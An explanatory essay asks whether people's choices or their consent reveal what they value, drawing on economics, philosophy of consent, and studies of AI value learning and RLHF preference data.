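# Whether consent or revealed choice shows what a person values

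## What a choice or an agreement could show

When a woman buys a used car for $6,000, people tend to conclude that she wanted the car more than the money, and that having it is probably good for her by her own standards. Economists reason this way from purchases on a large scale, and AI researchers do so from the tasks that people demonstrate to a machine and the answers that people rate. How far this reasoning can go depends partly on whether the conclusion is meant to be about preferences or values. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A value is what matters to the person, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether that is anything more than her preferences.

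An observer of the sale sees both a choice and an agreement. The woman chose the car over her outside option, the $6,000 and the bus she would have been left with if she had said no. She and the seller also agreed to the transaction. Here she did both by signing once, but one can happen without the other, and they support different conclusions.

### Three steps from a purchase to a value

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choice among open options, while a stated preference is one that the person reports in words or on a scale. Inferring the woman's values from her signature takes three steps. First, her signing has to express a preference among the options as she saw them. Second, that preference has to carry over to the options as they were, with the car's actual gearbox and mileage. Third, her preference among the actual options has to fit what matters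 to her.

Economists often take similar steps for granted. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) write that the standard approach assumes that a person identifies her options objectively, that her choices are consistent with following a single ranking, and that this ranking is the same as her "mental preferences", her attitudes to the options whether or not she ever chooses among them. They see no reason to assume in advance that the two match.

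An act done by a slip does not show what the person prefers. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as the error of doing something one did not intend. If the woman buys online and clicks on the listing above the one she meant, her click does not show how she ranks the two cars. Slips of this sort usually come to light because the buyer soon contacts the seller.

False beliefs are harder to spot. Suppose someone has wound back the odometer, and a buyer pays $6,000 for a car that she thinks has done 40,000 miles when it has done 140,000. Her choice shows that she prefers a 40,000-mile car to $6,000, but not that she prefers the car she bought. Rubinstein and Salant give an example in which nobody lies. A man receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, and picks A. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he never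 read the files and prefers whatever is on top of a pile. The observer thought he was choosing between candidates, when he was choosing between positions in the pile. An observer therefore needs some idea of what the chooser believed, which a theory limited to behaviour has trouble supplying. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had mistaken a reasonable concern with testability for a demand to do without unobservable states of mind.

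Even if she means to buy the car and knows all about it, her choice may not show what she values. She may have bought the sports model to impress her former colleagues while wishing she did not care what they think. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2008) gives a clearer case in an answer to a reader's question. Alice wants to have sex with Bob but does not approve of the desire, because Bob is married. If Alice acted on it, her act would reveal a real preference that she rejects.

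Rubinstein and Salant give the extreme case of a person who has a clear idea of what makes him happy but, because of a flaw in his decision-making, always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices would pass the consistency test that economists apply to purchases, but an observer who used them to judge his well-being would rank his options in reverse order.

Choices cannot reveal some preferences, even when people choose well. Suppose two people each pick *a* or *b*, and neither controls what the other picks. Both would most like to end up at *a* together, next at *b* together, and least of all apart. Each person's choices can reveal that she prefers matching the other to missing her. But no choice in this game can reveal that she prefers meeting at *a* to meeting at *b*, because she cannot choose between those two outcomes on her own. Rubinstein and Salant use this case to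 argue against the idea that economists could judge outcomes by behaviour alone, because the claim that meeting at *b* is worse for both than meeting at *a* rests on a preference that neither has had the chance to act on.

### Choice and consent

Consent is an act by which a person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong her. A dealer who took $6,000 from the woman's account would be stealing if she had not agreed to pay him. Dougherty (2021) writes in *Consent* that consent of this kind "releases people from duties". According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers and the public agree almost universally that valid consent has this effect.

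People consent to things they do not want. Most people do not want to have surgery, as The Philosophical Salon's *Consent is not a Contract* points out, though patients who agree to it do want its intended result. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes a favour where even the result may not matter to the person consenting. A man lends his car to a friend who needs to reach the airport. He may have no interest in the friend's driving it and may consent only because giving permission expresses the friendship, so it makes no difference to him whether the friend uses the car. In that case, his consent does not show that he likes having his car borrowed.

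Ordinary speakers seem to think that a person who consents to an act is on the receiving end of it and wants it as a means to something else. Garzón, Suárez Muñoz and Rodríguez Hannikainen found this in *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, which studied how 1,232 participants judged and interpreted expressions of consent.

Pressure can lead people to agree to things they want even less. In a case from the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026), Holt has never wanted children but lives in a society that punishes childless people, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt agrees to have a child to escape the penalties, still not wanting one. The agreement is good evidence that Holt preferred having a child to facing the penalties, but poor evidence of whether Holt would prefer having a child to being left alone. Any agreement has this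 limit, because it shows only how someone ranks the offer against what happens if they refuse. Raising the child then transforms Holt, and the post uses the case to argue that preferences rooted in unjust pressure can sometimes still ground effective consent.

It is just as common to want something without consenting to it. Renzo quotes the philosopher Victor Tadros, who holds that a person can want someone to do something without trying to tell him so, but cannot consent to it without trying to tell him. Renzo disagrees that consent requires trying to tell the other person. He imagines a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son reaches for money in the father's car. The father silently waives his claim to the money so that his son will not become a thief. Renzo counts this as consent, but admits that some will disagree. If he is right, the father has consented to something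 he does not want, since he would presumably much prefer that his son left the money alone. On Tadros's account, the father has not consented, because he never tried to tell his son.

### Evidence and permission

The woman's agreement to buy the car is therefore evidence of what she values, though other evidence can outweigh it. It also changes what the dealer may do by giving him permission, which can be valid even if it doesn't accurately reflect her values. If he disclosed every fault and the car still suits her badly, he may keep the money, even though her agreement was a misleading sign of what was good for her.

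In the reverse case, the dealer has her search history, her budget and three messages to her sister about this car, and he is 99% sure she wants it at $6,000. He still may not deliver it and charge her card. The reader Haslanger was answering had raised nearly the same case, asking whether knowing "beyond any reasonable doubt" that someone wants our action is not the same as having consent. Haslanger replied that acting on a desire without the person's consent is wrong in most cases.

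People confuse consent as permission with consent as evidence of what a person values because the same conditions strengthen both. Dougherty notes that philosophers ask in what respects a person must be informed, free and competent for her consent to create a permission. Each of those conditions also makes her consent better evidence of what she values. If she understands what she is agreeing to and what will follow, her consent is usually both a sounder permission and stronger evidence than a signature on a form she has not read. But evidence comes in degrees, whereas the dealer at the end of the conversation either has permission to take the money or does not.

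### How strong the evidence is

The woman's yes to a deal can be evidence that it serves her values. Here, a deal serves her values if, by what matters to her, she does better with it than with her outside option. Suppose an observer who knows nothing else about a deal gives it a 50% chance of serving her values. Suppose also that she would accept 80% of the deals that serve her values and 20% of those that do not. Out of 100 deals, she would accept 40 of the 50 that serve her values and 10 of the 50 that do not. Of the 50 deals she accepts, 40 serve her values, so her yes raises the probability from 50% to 80%. By the same count, a no lowers it to 20%.

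The quick way to get this answer is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

(1 to 1) × (80% ÷ 20%) = 4 to 1, or 80%.

The strength of her yes as evidence depends on the ratio of the share of good deals she accepts to the share of bad deals she accepts. If she accepted 80% of both, the ratio would be 1 and the observer would learn nothing from her yes, however keen she sounded. Manipulation can weaken the evidence by raising the share of bad deals she accepts. The resulting probability also depends on how many of the offers she receives would serve her values. If only one in ten would, the same yes raises the probability that this one does to about 31%. The share may be even lower among investments sold by cold call.

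The figures 80 and 20 are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. To find out how often she accepts bad deals, someone has to sort the deals into good and bad by a test other than whether she accepted them.

### Value learning and RLHF

Some AI researchers want machines to make this kind of estimate. In value learning, a system estimates what people value from evidence such as their choices, and acts on the estimate. The estimate is often a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, so a machine should start out uncertain about them and learn about them from human behaviour. In his formal model, the assistance game, the robot's job is to maximise the human's payoffs, but only the human knows what they are. The robot begins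 with a probability for each set of payoffs the human might have and revises these probabilities as the human acts, much as the observer did with the car. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as evidence of a person's reward function, including demonstrations, comparisons between two options, and pushing the robot away or turning it off. They interpret each as a choice, often an implicit one, that is rational given some reward function.

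Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate higher. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant method for fine-tuning language models on human judgments and describes the simplest version in four steps. Human annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as whether they are harmful. If several annotators judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings. The developers use the results to build a reward model, which can score any output. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

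Both methods infer what a machine should do from what a person did, so they share the weaknesses of the inference about the car. Annotators make mistakes and hold false beliefs about what they are judging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring a wrong answer because it is fluent among the common errors in preference data. Collecting more ratings will not fix this if most annotators share the tendency. A system that learns from behaviour can also pick up desires that people have but reject. If an assistant has a record of a man's daily cigarette purchases but not of his attempts to quit, it will put cigarettes on the shopping list.

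Sometimes a rater may have no preference for a rating to reveal. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the psychologist Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, secretly swapped the choice, and found that subjects noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Subjects then gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. People would notice a swap when the stakes were higher, such as being given the wrong car, but comparing two similar paragraphs from a chatbot is probably closer to choosing between faces. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent from two existing datasets of ratings, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A good part of what a reward model learns about harm can therefore depend on people who may have had no settled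 opinion. The result does not prove the remaining annotators right, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Coyne distinguishes two ways to treat annotators' judgments. If they are evidence, developers should weigh them for accuracy. If they are an exercise of authority, developers have a reason to comply whether or not they think the judgments are correct. Coyne adds that a lone annotator has no such authority, but a random or representative group might if the developers agree to be bound by it. Most of the people who later use the model took no part in the rating, so even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences would not amount to those users' consent.

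Four views differ on how far choices and agreements show what a person values. The first holds that choices reveal preferences, so an observer can learn all he needs to know about what a person wants from her choices, provided they are consistent. The second holds that agreement is what counts. A sale, for example, is legitimate because both sides freely accepted it, and nobody has to find out whether it served their values. The third holds that choices must first be corrected, and that the guide to a person's values is what she would have chosen if she had known the facts and thought clearly. The fourth holds that values are not preferences, and that even a corrected ranking of options leaves out some of what matters to a person.

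## The view that choices reveal preferences

Economists long explained people's purchases by the satisfaction, or utility, they expected from them, although nobody could measure utility with any certainty. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". He based it on prices, budgets and purchases, which anyone can record. In his theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

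### Testing a shopper for consistency

The theory requires a shopper's purchases to be consistent. Samuelson's condition, known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if she buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she never buys B when she could have afforded A. For example, a shopper who buys only apples and bread could violate the axiom if prices change between two trips.

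| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | $1 | $2 |
| Price of a loaf | $2 | $1 |
| What she buys | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 2 loaves |
| What she pays | $10 | $10 |
| What the other day's basket would have cost | $8 | $8 |

On each day she could have bought the other day's basket and kept $2, so her choices reveal that she prefers each basket to the other. Indifference between the baskets does not explain this, because Monday's $10 would have bought 4 apples and 3 loaves, which is Friday's basket with an extra loaf. If she likes bread at all, she must have strictly preferred Monday's basket to Friday's when she chose it.

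She would have passed the test by buying 4 apples and 3 loaves on Monday and 3 apples and 4 loaves on Friday. Each basket costs $10 on the day she buys it and $11 on the other day. She could not have afforded Friday's basket on Monday or Monday's basket on Friday, so neither trip would have shown which one she prefers. Consistent choices can therefore reveal very little about a shopper's preferences.

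A failed test does not show what went wrong. Perhaps she had guests on Monday who eat a lot of bread, or perhaps she misread a label. The axiom also assumes that her tastes stayed the same all week, but it is not irrational for tastes to change.

The weak axiom applies only to pairs of baskets, so a shopper can satisfy it and still reveal a preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. Later economists added stronger conditions that rule out such loops at any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of a shopper's purchases and the prices she faced contains no loop, other than one that indifference could explain, then every basket can be given a number so that she always bought the highest-numbered basket she could afford, with larger baskets getting higher numbers. If the list does contain such a loop, no such numbering exists. An economist can therefore check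 from receipts alone whether a shopper behaves as if she always buys the best basket she can afford according to a fixed ranking.

Afriat proved that some ranking could have produced a shopper's consistent purchases, but not that the shopper has that ranking in mind. Many different sets of numbers will fit the same receipts.

By 1950 economists had shown that Samuelson's theory was equivalent to the utility theory he had set out to replace. Samuelson took this as a vindication. The critic Stanley Wong later thought it showed the opposite, because it meant Samuelson had only restated the old theory instead of replacing it.

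### Two things "revealed" can mean

Some economists define preference as choice. To them, "she prefers the car to $6,000" means only that she chose the car, or would choose it, when she could have kept the money. Others treat choice as evidence of preference, which they take to be something about her that, together with her beliefs, leads her to choose as she does.

*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. It is a truism that his choice reveals he would rather riot than not. Concluding that he wants a new government is a real inference, and it may be false, since he may have joined only because he thought it was dangerous to stay out.

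If preference is choice, an observer who sees what someone chooses can't be wrong about what she prefers, but he also can't use her preference to explain her choice. If he says that a woman bought a car because she preferred it, he is saying only that she bought it because she bought it. Including what she *would* choose helps a little, because he can then say that she prefers toast to bran flakes even if nobody has ever offered her both. But nobody has observed that choice, so he has to predict it, and to do that he has to suppose that something about her now would lead her to choose the toast.

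The view that choices reveal preferences bears on what people value only if it treats choices as evidence of what they value. An economist who defines "prefers" as "chooses" has not taken a position on whether a person's purchases show what matters to her.

### Why trust choices over words

Choosing means giving something up. A woman who buys a car for $6,000 gives up whatever else the money could have bought. If she only tells a survey that she would pay $6,000, she gives up nothing, even if she answers out of carelessness, politeness or vanity.

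She also knows her own circumstances, such as how far she drives, that low seats hurt her back, and that her brother can fix this make of car. An economist trying to work out the best car for her would miss most of this, and she would probably forget half of it if he asked. Her choice can still reflect all of it. The standard argument that both sides gain from a trade also relies on buyers and sellers knowing their own circumstances.

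Revealed preferences also have practical advantages for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which considers them as something an AI system might aim to satisfy, points out that behaviour is data a system can get and that welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. It adds that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people face in real life. Even ten years of someone's grocery receipts would be little help in working out how she wants a machine to act in an emergency.

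### Showing an AI agent or telling it

If choices carry more information than words, an AI agent that has seen a person's choices should act for her better than one that has read her instructions. Ellis and Huang tested this with lotteries in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026). They recruited American adults online and analysed results from 267 of them, after excluding people who wrote useless instructions or pasted them in from elsewhere.

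Each subject first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on the screen, they wrote a prompt describing how an AI agent should choose for them, and decided whether to give the agent the prompt or the record of their choices. After that, they chose for themselves in 13 new, similar pairs. Each subject's bonus came from one lottery, drawn at random from their own later choices and the choices agents had made for them.

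Ellis and Huang gave the 13 early choices to one agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, and the written prompt to another. They counted how many of the later choices each agent predicted.

| What the prediction was based on | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
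| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is small, but it is too consistent across subjects to be chance. An agent that knew nothing about the subject got 65% right (first row), so the choices added nine points and the prompt added six. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to catch inconsistencies. Two choices from easy pairs did worse than the prompt, presumably because nearly everybody answers those the same way.

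The problem seems to be how people write prompts, rather than prompts themselves. When Claude wrote a description of a subject's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description did about as well as one given the choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. So a written description can convey the information, though Claude based its descriptions on choices.

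Results also varied a lot around the average. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and prompts for 28%, with the rest tied. Subjects were bad at telling which worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% handed over the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistake was in their expectations. This counts somewhat against the idea that the chooser knows best, since she may know her circumstances without knowing whether her choices or her words convey them better.

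Ellis and Huang got similar results when they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, but the two models handled conflicting evidence differently. When an agent given only the prompt disagreed with one given only the choices, Claude agents given both the prompt and the choices followed the prompt 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT agents.

For all of these scores, Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct when it matches the subject's later choice, which they call the ground truth. Suppose a subject writes that she never wants to risk leaving with nothing, and then, tired by the tenth pair, picks a long shot. An agent that obeys her instruction loses a point. The scoring rests on the assumption that her later choice shows what she prefers and her instruction does not, which is what is in dispute. It gives the agent with the early choices a further advantage, because if she makes the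 same mistake in both rounds, that agent can learn the mistake and score points for repeating it.

Some pairs of choices were designed to catch inconsistencies. In one example, people choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. (The chances are from the experiment and the amounts are invented.) Many people take the sure $30 in the first pair and the chance of $40 in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, counts this as inconsistent because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Each further inconsistency of this kind was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt but only 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such subjects may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.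 The scores would also fit if the pattern were an error that was missing from the prompts but present in the choices.

The easy pairs are the best evidence that choices convey more. In these pairs, one lottery either beats the other whatever the subject's attitude to risk or pays much more on average, so the later choice was probably what the subject wanted. The agent with the choices scored 99% on these pairs, and the agent with the prompt scored 95%. The comparison is less secure for the other pairs, and Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices diverge, for instance because she gives too much weight to the present.

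### Saying one thing and rewarding another

When people judge AI systems, what they say they value differs from what they choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities of an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening request, so Chen and colleagues could compare ratings of different answers to the same request.

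Length, which the survey had never mentioned, was the feature most strongly linked to high ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with ratings 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had on average rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100. Chen and colleagues also matched each quality with a text feature meant to capture it, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. On average, they could not detect any tendency for people who cared more about a quality to give more weight to its matching feature.

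When Chen and colleagues instead measured the qualities by how other participants had perceived each model's answers, people who gave a quality high priority did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The earlier result may therefore not mean that people are insincere in what they say about AI, since counting cautious phrases seems to be a poor way to tell whether readers find an answer safe. Specific requests also matched behaviour. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

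On length, the survey probably shows what these people value better than the ratings do. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. A participant who wants information and takes length as a sign of it will rate long answers highly even if she doesn't care about length itself. Her survey answer states what matters to her, while her rating also depends on her guess about which answer has more of it. If the longer answer is padded with invented facts, only her rating misrepresents what she values.

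A model with no personal information put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time, and adding people's stated priorities from the survey did not detectably improve its predictions of their ratings. A person's survey response can still be a true report of what she wants from an answer, even if it poorly predicts her next rating.

The second case seems to give more support to the view that choices reveal preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 15 pairs of imagined emails to each of 50 people who handle a lot of work email, and asked which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft for them. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. When participants ranked these four factors afterwards, they put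 urgency first on average, but urgency had no overall relation to their picks, and effort was the best predictor.

Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the picks with simple rules. Weighting the factors by people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of the picks correctly, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the picks. Lai and colleagues suspect that people find it more respectable to ask for help with a deadline than to admit that they want to avoid hard work. This explanation illustrates why economists give little weight to what people say they value. Lai and colleagues also think that urgent emails come to mind more easily because they are stressful.

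But the gap is smaller than it sounds. On a scale where 1 is most important, urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18. The rule based on stated rankings gave them weights of 40% and 30% despite this slight difference. The best rule also had an advantage because its weights came from the participants' own picks. Urgency may also have had opposite effects for routine and new requests. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was new, although this pattern was not statistically significant.

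The picks are probably the better guide to when people want help, because people were choosing when to get it. To rank their reasons, they had to work out what had influenced those choices, which is harder. A person can misjudge those influences and still be right that she wants to meet her deadlines.

Unlike car buyers, participants in the two studies did not have to live with their choices. No participant had to send the AI's draft to a client, and a PRISM rater lost nothing by giving a padded answer 90 out of 100. The argument that choices reveal preferences because people give something up to make them does not apply to such ratings. It applies to little of the rating data that AI developers collect, unless they find a way to make raters bear the consequences.

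### The last apple

Even choices that involve a sacrifice depend on what else is on offer, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the bowl and she thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there were two apples, she would take one. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she picks nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, but there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

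In Sen's second case, an acquaintance invites someone in for tea, and she accepts. If he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have gone home. She does not want the cocaine, but adding it reverses her choice between having tea and going home, because she learns something about her host from the offer.

An economist can repair the theory by describing the options more finely. The guest's choices are consistent if she prefers an apple to nothing when another apple remains, and prefers nothing to the last apple. But the same repair would also make the shopper who bought apples and bread consistent, because four loaves on Monday and four loaves on Friday could count as different goods. If the observer may split options whenever he likes, no purchases can fail the test of consistency.

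So he needs a reason to treat the apples as different options but the loaves as the same one. The obvious reason is that taking the last apple matters to the guest, while the day of the week doesn't matter to the shopper. That may well be true, but he cannot infer it from the choices he is trying to interpret. He must already know something about what people care about to work out what their choices reveal. Researchers who infer a reward function from behaviour face the same problem when they decide how to describe the options a person had.

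### What the chooser believed

Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose two women buy the same model of sedan from the same dealer. One prefers it to a hatchback that is also for sale. The other prefers the hatchback but wrongly believes that the dealer has already sold it. An observer who knows that both cars were for sale will conclude that both women prefer the sedan, and he will be wrong about the second.

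Unlike a buyer deceived about the car's mileage, the second woman knows all about the car she is buying but is mistaken about what she could have had instead. That matters because a revealed preference is always a preference for one thing over another. In ordinary shopping, the observer seldom knows what the buyer thought her alternatives were. When she leaves a market with an orange, the observer cannot tell whether she chose it over an apple, a bus fare or an hour's parking.

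In Ellis and Huang's own experiment, subjects decided whether to hand over the prompt or the choices, with money at stake. Taken at face value, this decision revealed that subjects who handed over the prompt preferred the prompt agent to act for them. Ellis and Huang conclude instead that many of these subjects picked the worse agent by mistake. They can conclude this because they asked subjects how well they expected each agent to do.

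### Two replies

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economists then at Princeton, defended the older approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economics and psychology address different questions and use different evidence. In their view, economists want to explain and predict choices and make no claims in their models about what goes on in the chooser's head, so findings about feelings or the brain cannot refute those models. A commentary on an early version at Econlib (2006) compared this argument to dismissing a study of cats offered as disproof of a theorem about prime numbers. The commentator found the basic observation sensible but thought that Gul and Pesendorfer took it too far.

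The reply is a fair defence of much of what economists do. To forecast how many people will switch to the bus if petrol goes up by 10%, an economist often doesn't need to know how drivers feel about buses. The defence works less well when the choices are new. Suppose a woman voted for one of two candidates last year, and this year two different people are standing. Her old vote helps a forecaster only if he treats it as a sign of which policies she likes.

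The reply concedes too much to help answer what people value. Gul and Pesendorfer also define a person's welfare by what she would choose, so in their terms it makes no sense to ask whether her choices are good for her. Economists may define welfare this way, but a developer who builds a machine to act for people needs a reason to follow their choices, and the definition does not supply one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what AI systems do, and suggests that satisfying them may be only a very weak stand-in for something like happiness or autonomy. That assessment seems about right for a click on a rating scale, but too harsh for a careful $6,000 purchase.

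Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists have to say something about the mind, but only to describe the options a person chose between. The preference itself can remain a fact about behaviour. On this approach, an economist would model the second woman at the dealership as choosing between the sedan and the bus, since those were the only options she thought she had. Her choice then reveals no preference for the sedan over the hatchback, so the false conclusion no longer follows. The same approach works for the apples if the guest saw her options as the last apple or nothing.

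This answers the charge that the theory is incoherent, and economists can go on using it much as before. But an observer now has to know more than what a person bought. The two women signed the same contract for the same car at the same price, yet on Thoma's account they made different choices, and an observer couldn't tell from the dealer's sales records which of them wanted the hatchback.

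## The view that agreement is what counts

The dealer who sold those two women the same sedan does not need to know which of them wanted the hatchback. He may keep both payments because both women signed. Some economists and philosophers similarly think that when two people freely agree to a deal, an outsider can judge it without knowing what either person was thinking.

People defend this view with two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that agreement is evidence of gain, because each side would have refused if they hadn't expected to do better with the deal than without it. The other is that agreement is itself the standard for judging a deal, so nobody has to find out whether it served anyone's values. If a deal goes badly, someone who took the agreement as evidence of gain has to admit that it misled them, but someone who treats agreement as the standard doesn't have to revise their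 judgment of the deal.

### How both sides can gain

Economists hold that both sides can gain from a trade if each values what they get more than what they give up. *The Metaphysics of Economic Exchanges* (Massin and Tieffenbach, 2017) describes how this answers a dilemma in which trading things of equal worth seems pointless, and trading things of unequal worth seems to benefit one side at the other's expense. Suppose Julie sells Paul her bike for $140, when she would have accepted anything over $100 and he would have paid anything up to $180. Each comes out $40 ahead by their own valuation.

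Julie and Paul hold these valuations before the exchange, and Massin and Tieffenbach note that the valuations can turn out to be wrong. Paul may find the bike too small, and Julie may miss it. Their agreement shows only that each expected to gain.

The American economist Murray Rothbard built a theory of welfare on agreements like theirs. Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, used the term "demonstrated preference" for the idea that a person's actual choice reveals what she prefers. Unlike Samuelson, he rejected comparing a shopper's purchases on different days, because he thought nobody could establish whether a person's ranking stays the same over time. He argued that an exchange demonstrates that both parties "benefit (or more strictly, expect to benefit)". He drops the qualification in his next sentence and goes on to conclude that the free market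 always increases social utility and that no act of government can increase it.

If people merely expect to benefit from their deals, it follows only that a free market lets them make every deal that looks good to them at the time. That counts in the market's favour, but a law against winding back odometers could still leave car buyers with better cars.

Rothbard also considers a man who hates to see his neighbours prosper. Their trades seem to make him worse off, which would mean that the market does not benefit everyone. Rothbard replies that the man's envy does not count, because he has only talked about it and might be joking or lying. Rothbard thus gives weight only to choices and none to words. Yet he also says that when a government forbids two people to trade, both lose, because they would otherwise have made the exchange. That inference is sensible, but it relies on preferences about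 a trade that never happened, and he had ruled out such hypothetical preferences.

Rothbard's followers and critics still argue about how much the idea of demonstrated preference can support. Megger (2024) finds that it is not enough to establish Rothbard's conclusions about welfare. Fegley and Israel, in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, reply that two other critics have misunderstood what Austrian economists mean by welfare. If welfare means only what people's choices demonstrate, the conclusions are easier to defend, but a buyer can learn less from them about whether she will be glad she bought the car.

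Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, argued in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication* (Posner, 1980) that judges should favour rules that make society wealthier, and that people can be said to consent to such rules even when the rules leave them worse off. A man who buys a lottery ticket and wins nothing has consented to the loss, provided nobody cheated or forced him. Posner thought many business losses are similar, because people who enter a risky trade expect higher returns to make up for the risk.

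The lottery player chose to buy a ticket, but Posner extends the argument to legal rules that nobody was asked about. He has to infer people's consent to these rules from the fact that the rules would probably benefit them. The judge therefore works out what is good for people and then credits them with having agreed, rather than learning what is good for them from their agreement.

### Agreement without evidence

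The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought people's agreement could justify a transfer whether or not it showed that they gained. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a person is entitled to what she has if she acquired it justly or received it from someone who was entitled to it and chose to hand it over. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. Nozick holds that if the fans were entitled to their money beforehand, Chamberlain is entitled to it now. On this view, a fan who was bored by the game has no claim to get the 25 cents back.

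The economist James Buchanan treated agreement as the test of efficiency. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Liberty Matters' *Ideal Voluntariness* reports that Buchanan suggested the only way to identify one is by the unanimous agreement of those concerned. An economist who thinks a town would gain by moving its bus depot can propose the move, along with payments to the people who would live next to the new site. If everyone accepts, he was right, but if somebody refuses, he cannot overrule her by citing his own calculation of her gains.

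This test keeps economists from claiming to know more about people than they do, but agreement is more reliable evidence of what people value than refusal is. Because everyone has a veto, a resident who would be happy with the new depot may refuse it in the hope of a bigger payment. Buchanan's test would then reject a change that benefits everybody.

Robert Sugden, a British economist, defends agreement in a way that avoids most of the problems with revealed preference. His book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) accepts the evidence that people's choices are often inconsistent. Suppose a man buys a salad when he walks past the salad bar first and a burger when he walks past the grill first. He may have no settled preference between them. Sugden argues that the man can still want both to be on sale, so that he can have whichever he turns out to want. A market serves him well if it gives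 him opportunities for deals that he and others are willing to make, and nobody has to decide which lunch he truly prefers.

Someone who is trying to quit smoking might prefer that the shop near her flat did not sell cigarettes, because the extra option is a nuisance to her. Sugden doubts that people want their options restricted as often as behavioural economists suppose. He may be right about everyday choices such as what to eat for lunch, but his claim is harder to believe about gambling apps. Even there, a person may want to choose her own restrictions rather than have an official choose them.

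All three writers give reasons to respect agreements that went badly for someone, but those reasons are about what people are entitled to do. An observer can't learn whether the fans enjoyed the game from the fact that Chamberlain may keep the money. So these reasons don't show that an AI system could avoid having to infer people's values by asking permission before acting.

### Consent as obedience

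In *Authority, Autonomy, and Choice* (1985), the legal scholar Robin West identified two assumptions about consent in Posner's argument. He openly assumed that respecting a person's autonomy requires only their consent. He also assumed, without saying so, that people consent to changes to make themselves better off. West called the second assumption a simplistic and false account of human motives. She thought people often consent because they want to submit to an authority, whatever the effect on them.

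West drew her examples from Franz Kafka. In his story *The Judgment*, a father sentences his grown son to death by drowning, and the son runs to a bridge and lets himself fall. In *A Hunger Artist*, a man starves himself in a cage for an audience that eventually loses interest. West argued that Kafka's characters accept what happens to them and that everyone around them treats this acceptance as settling the matter. In her view, the stories show what a world would be like if consent put every arrangement beyond criticism.

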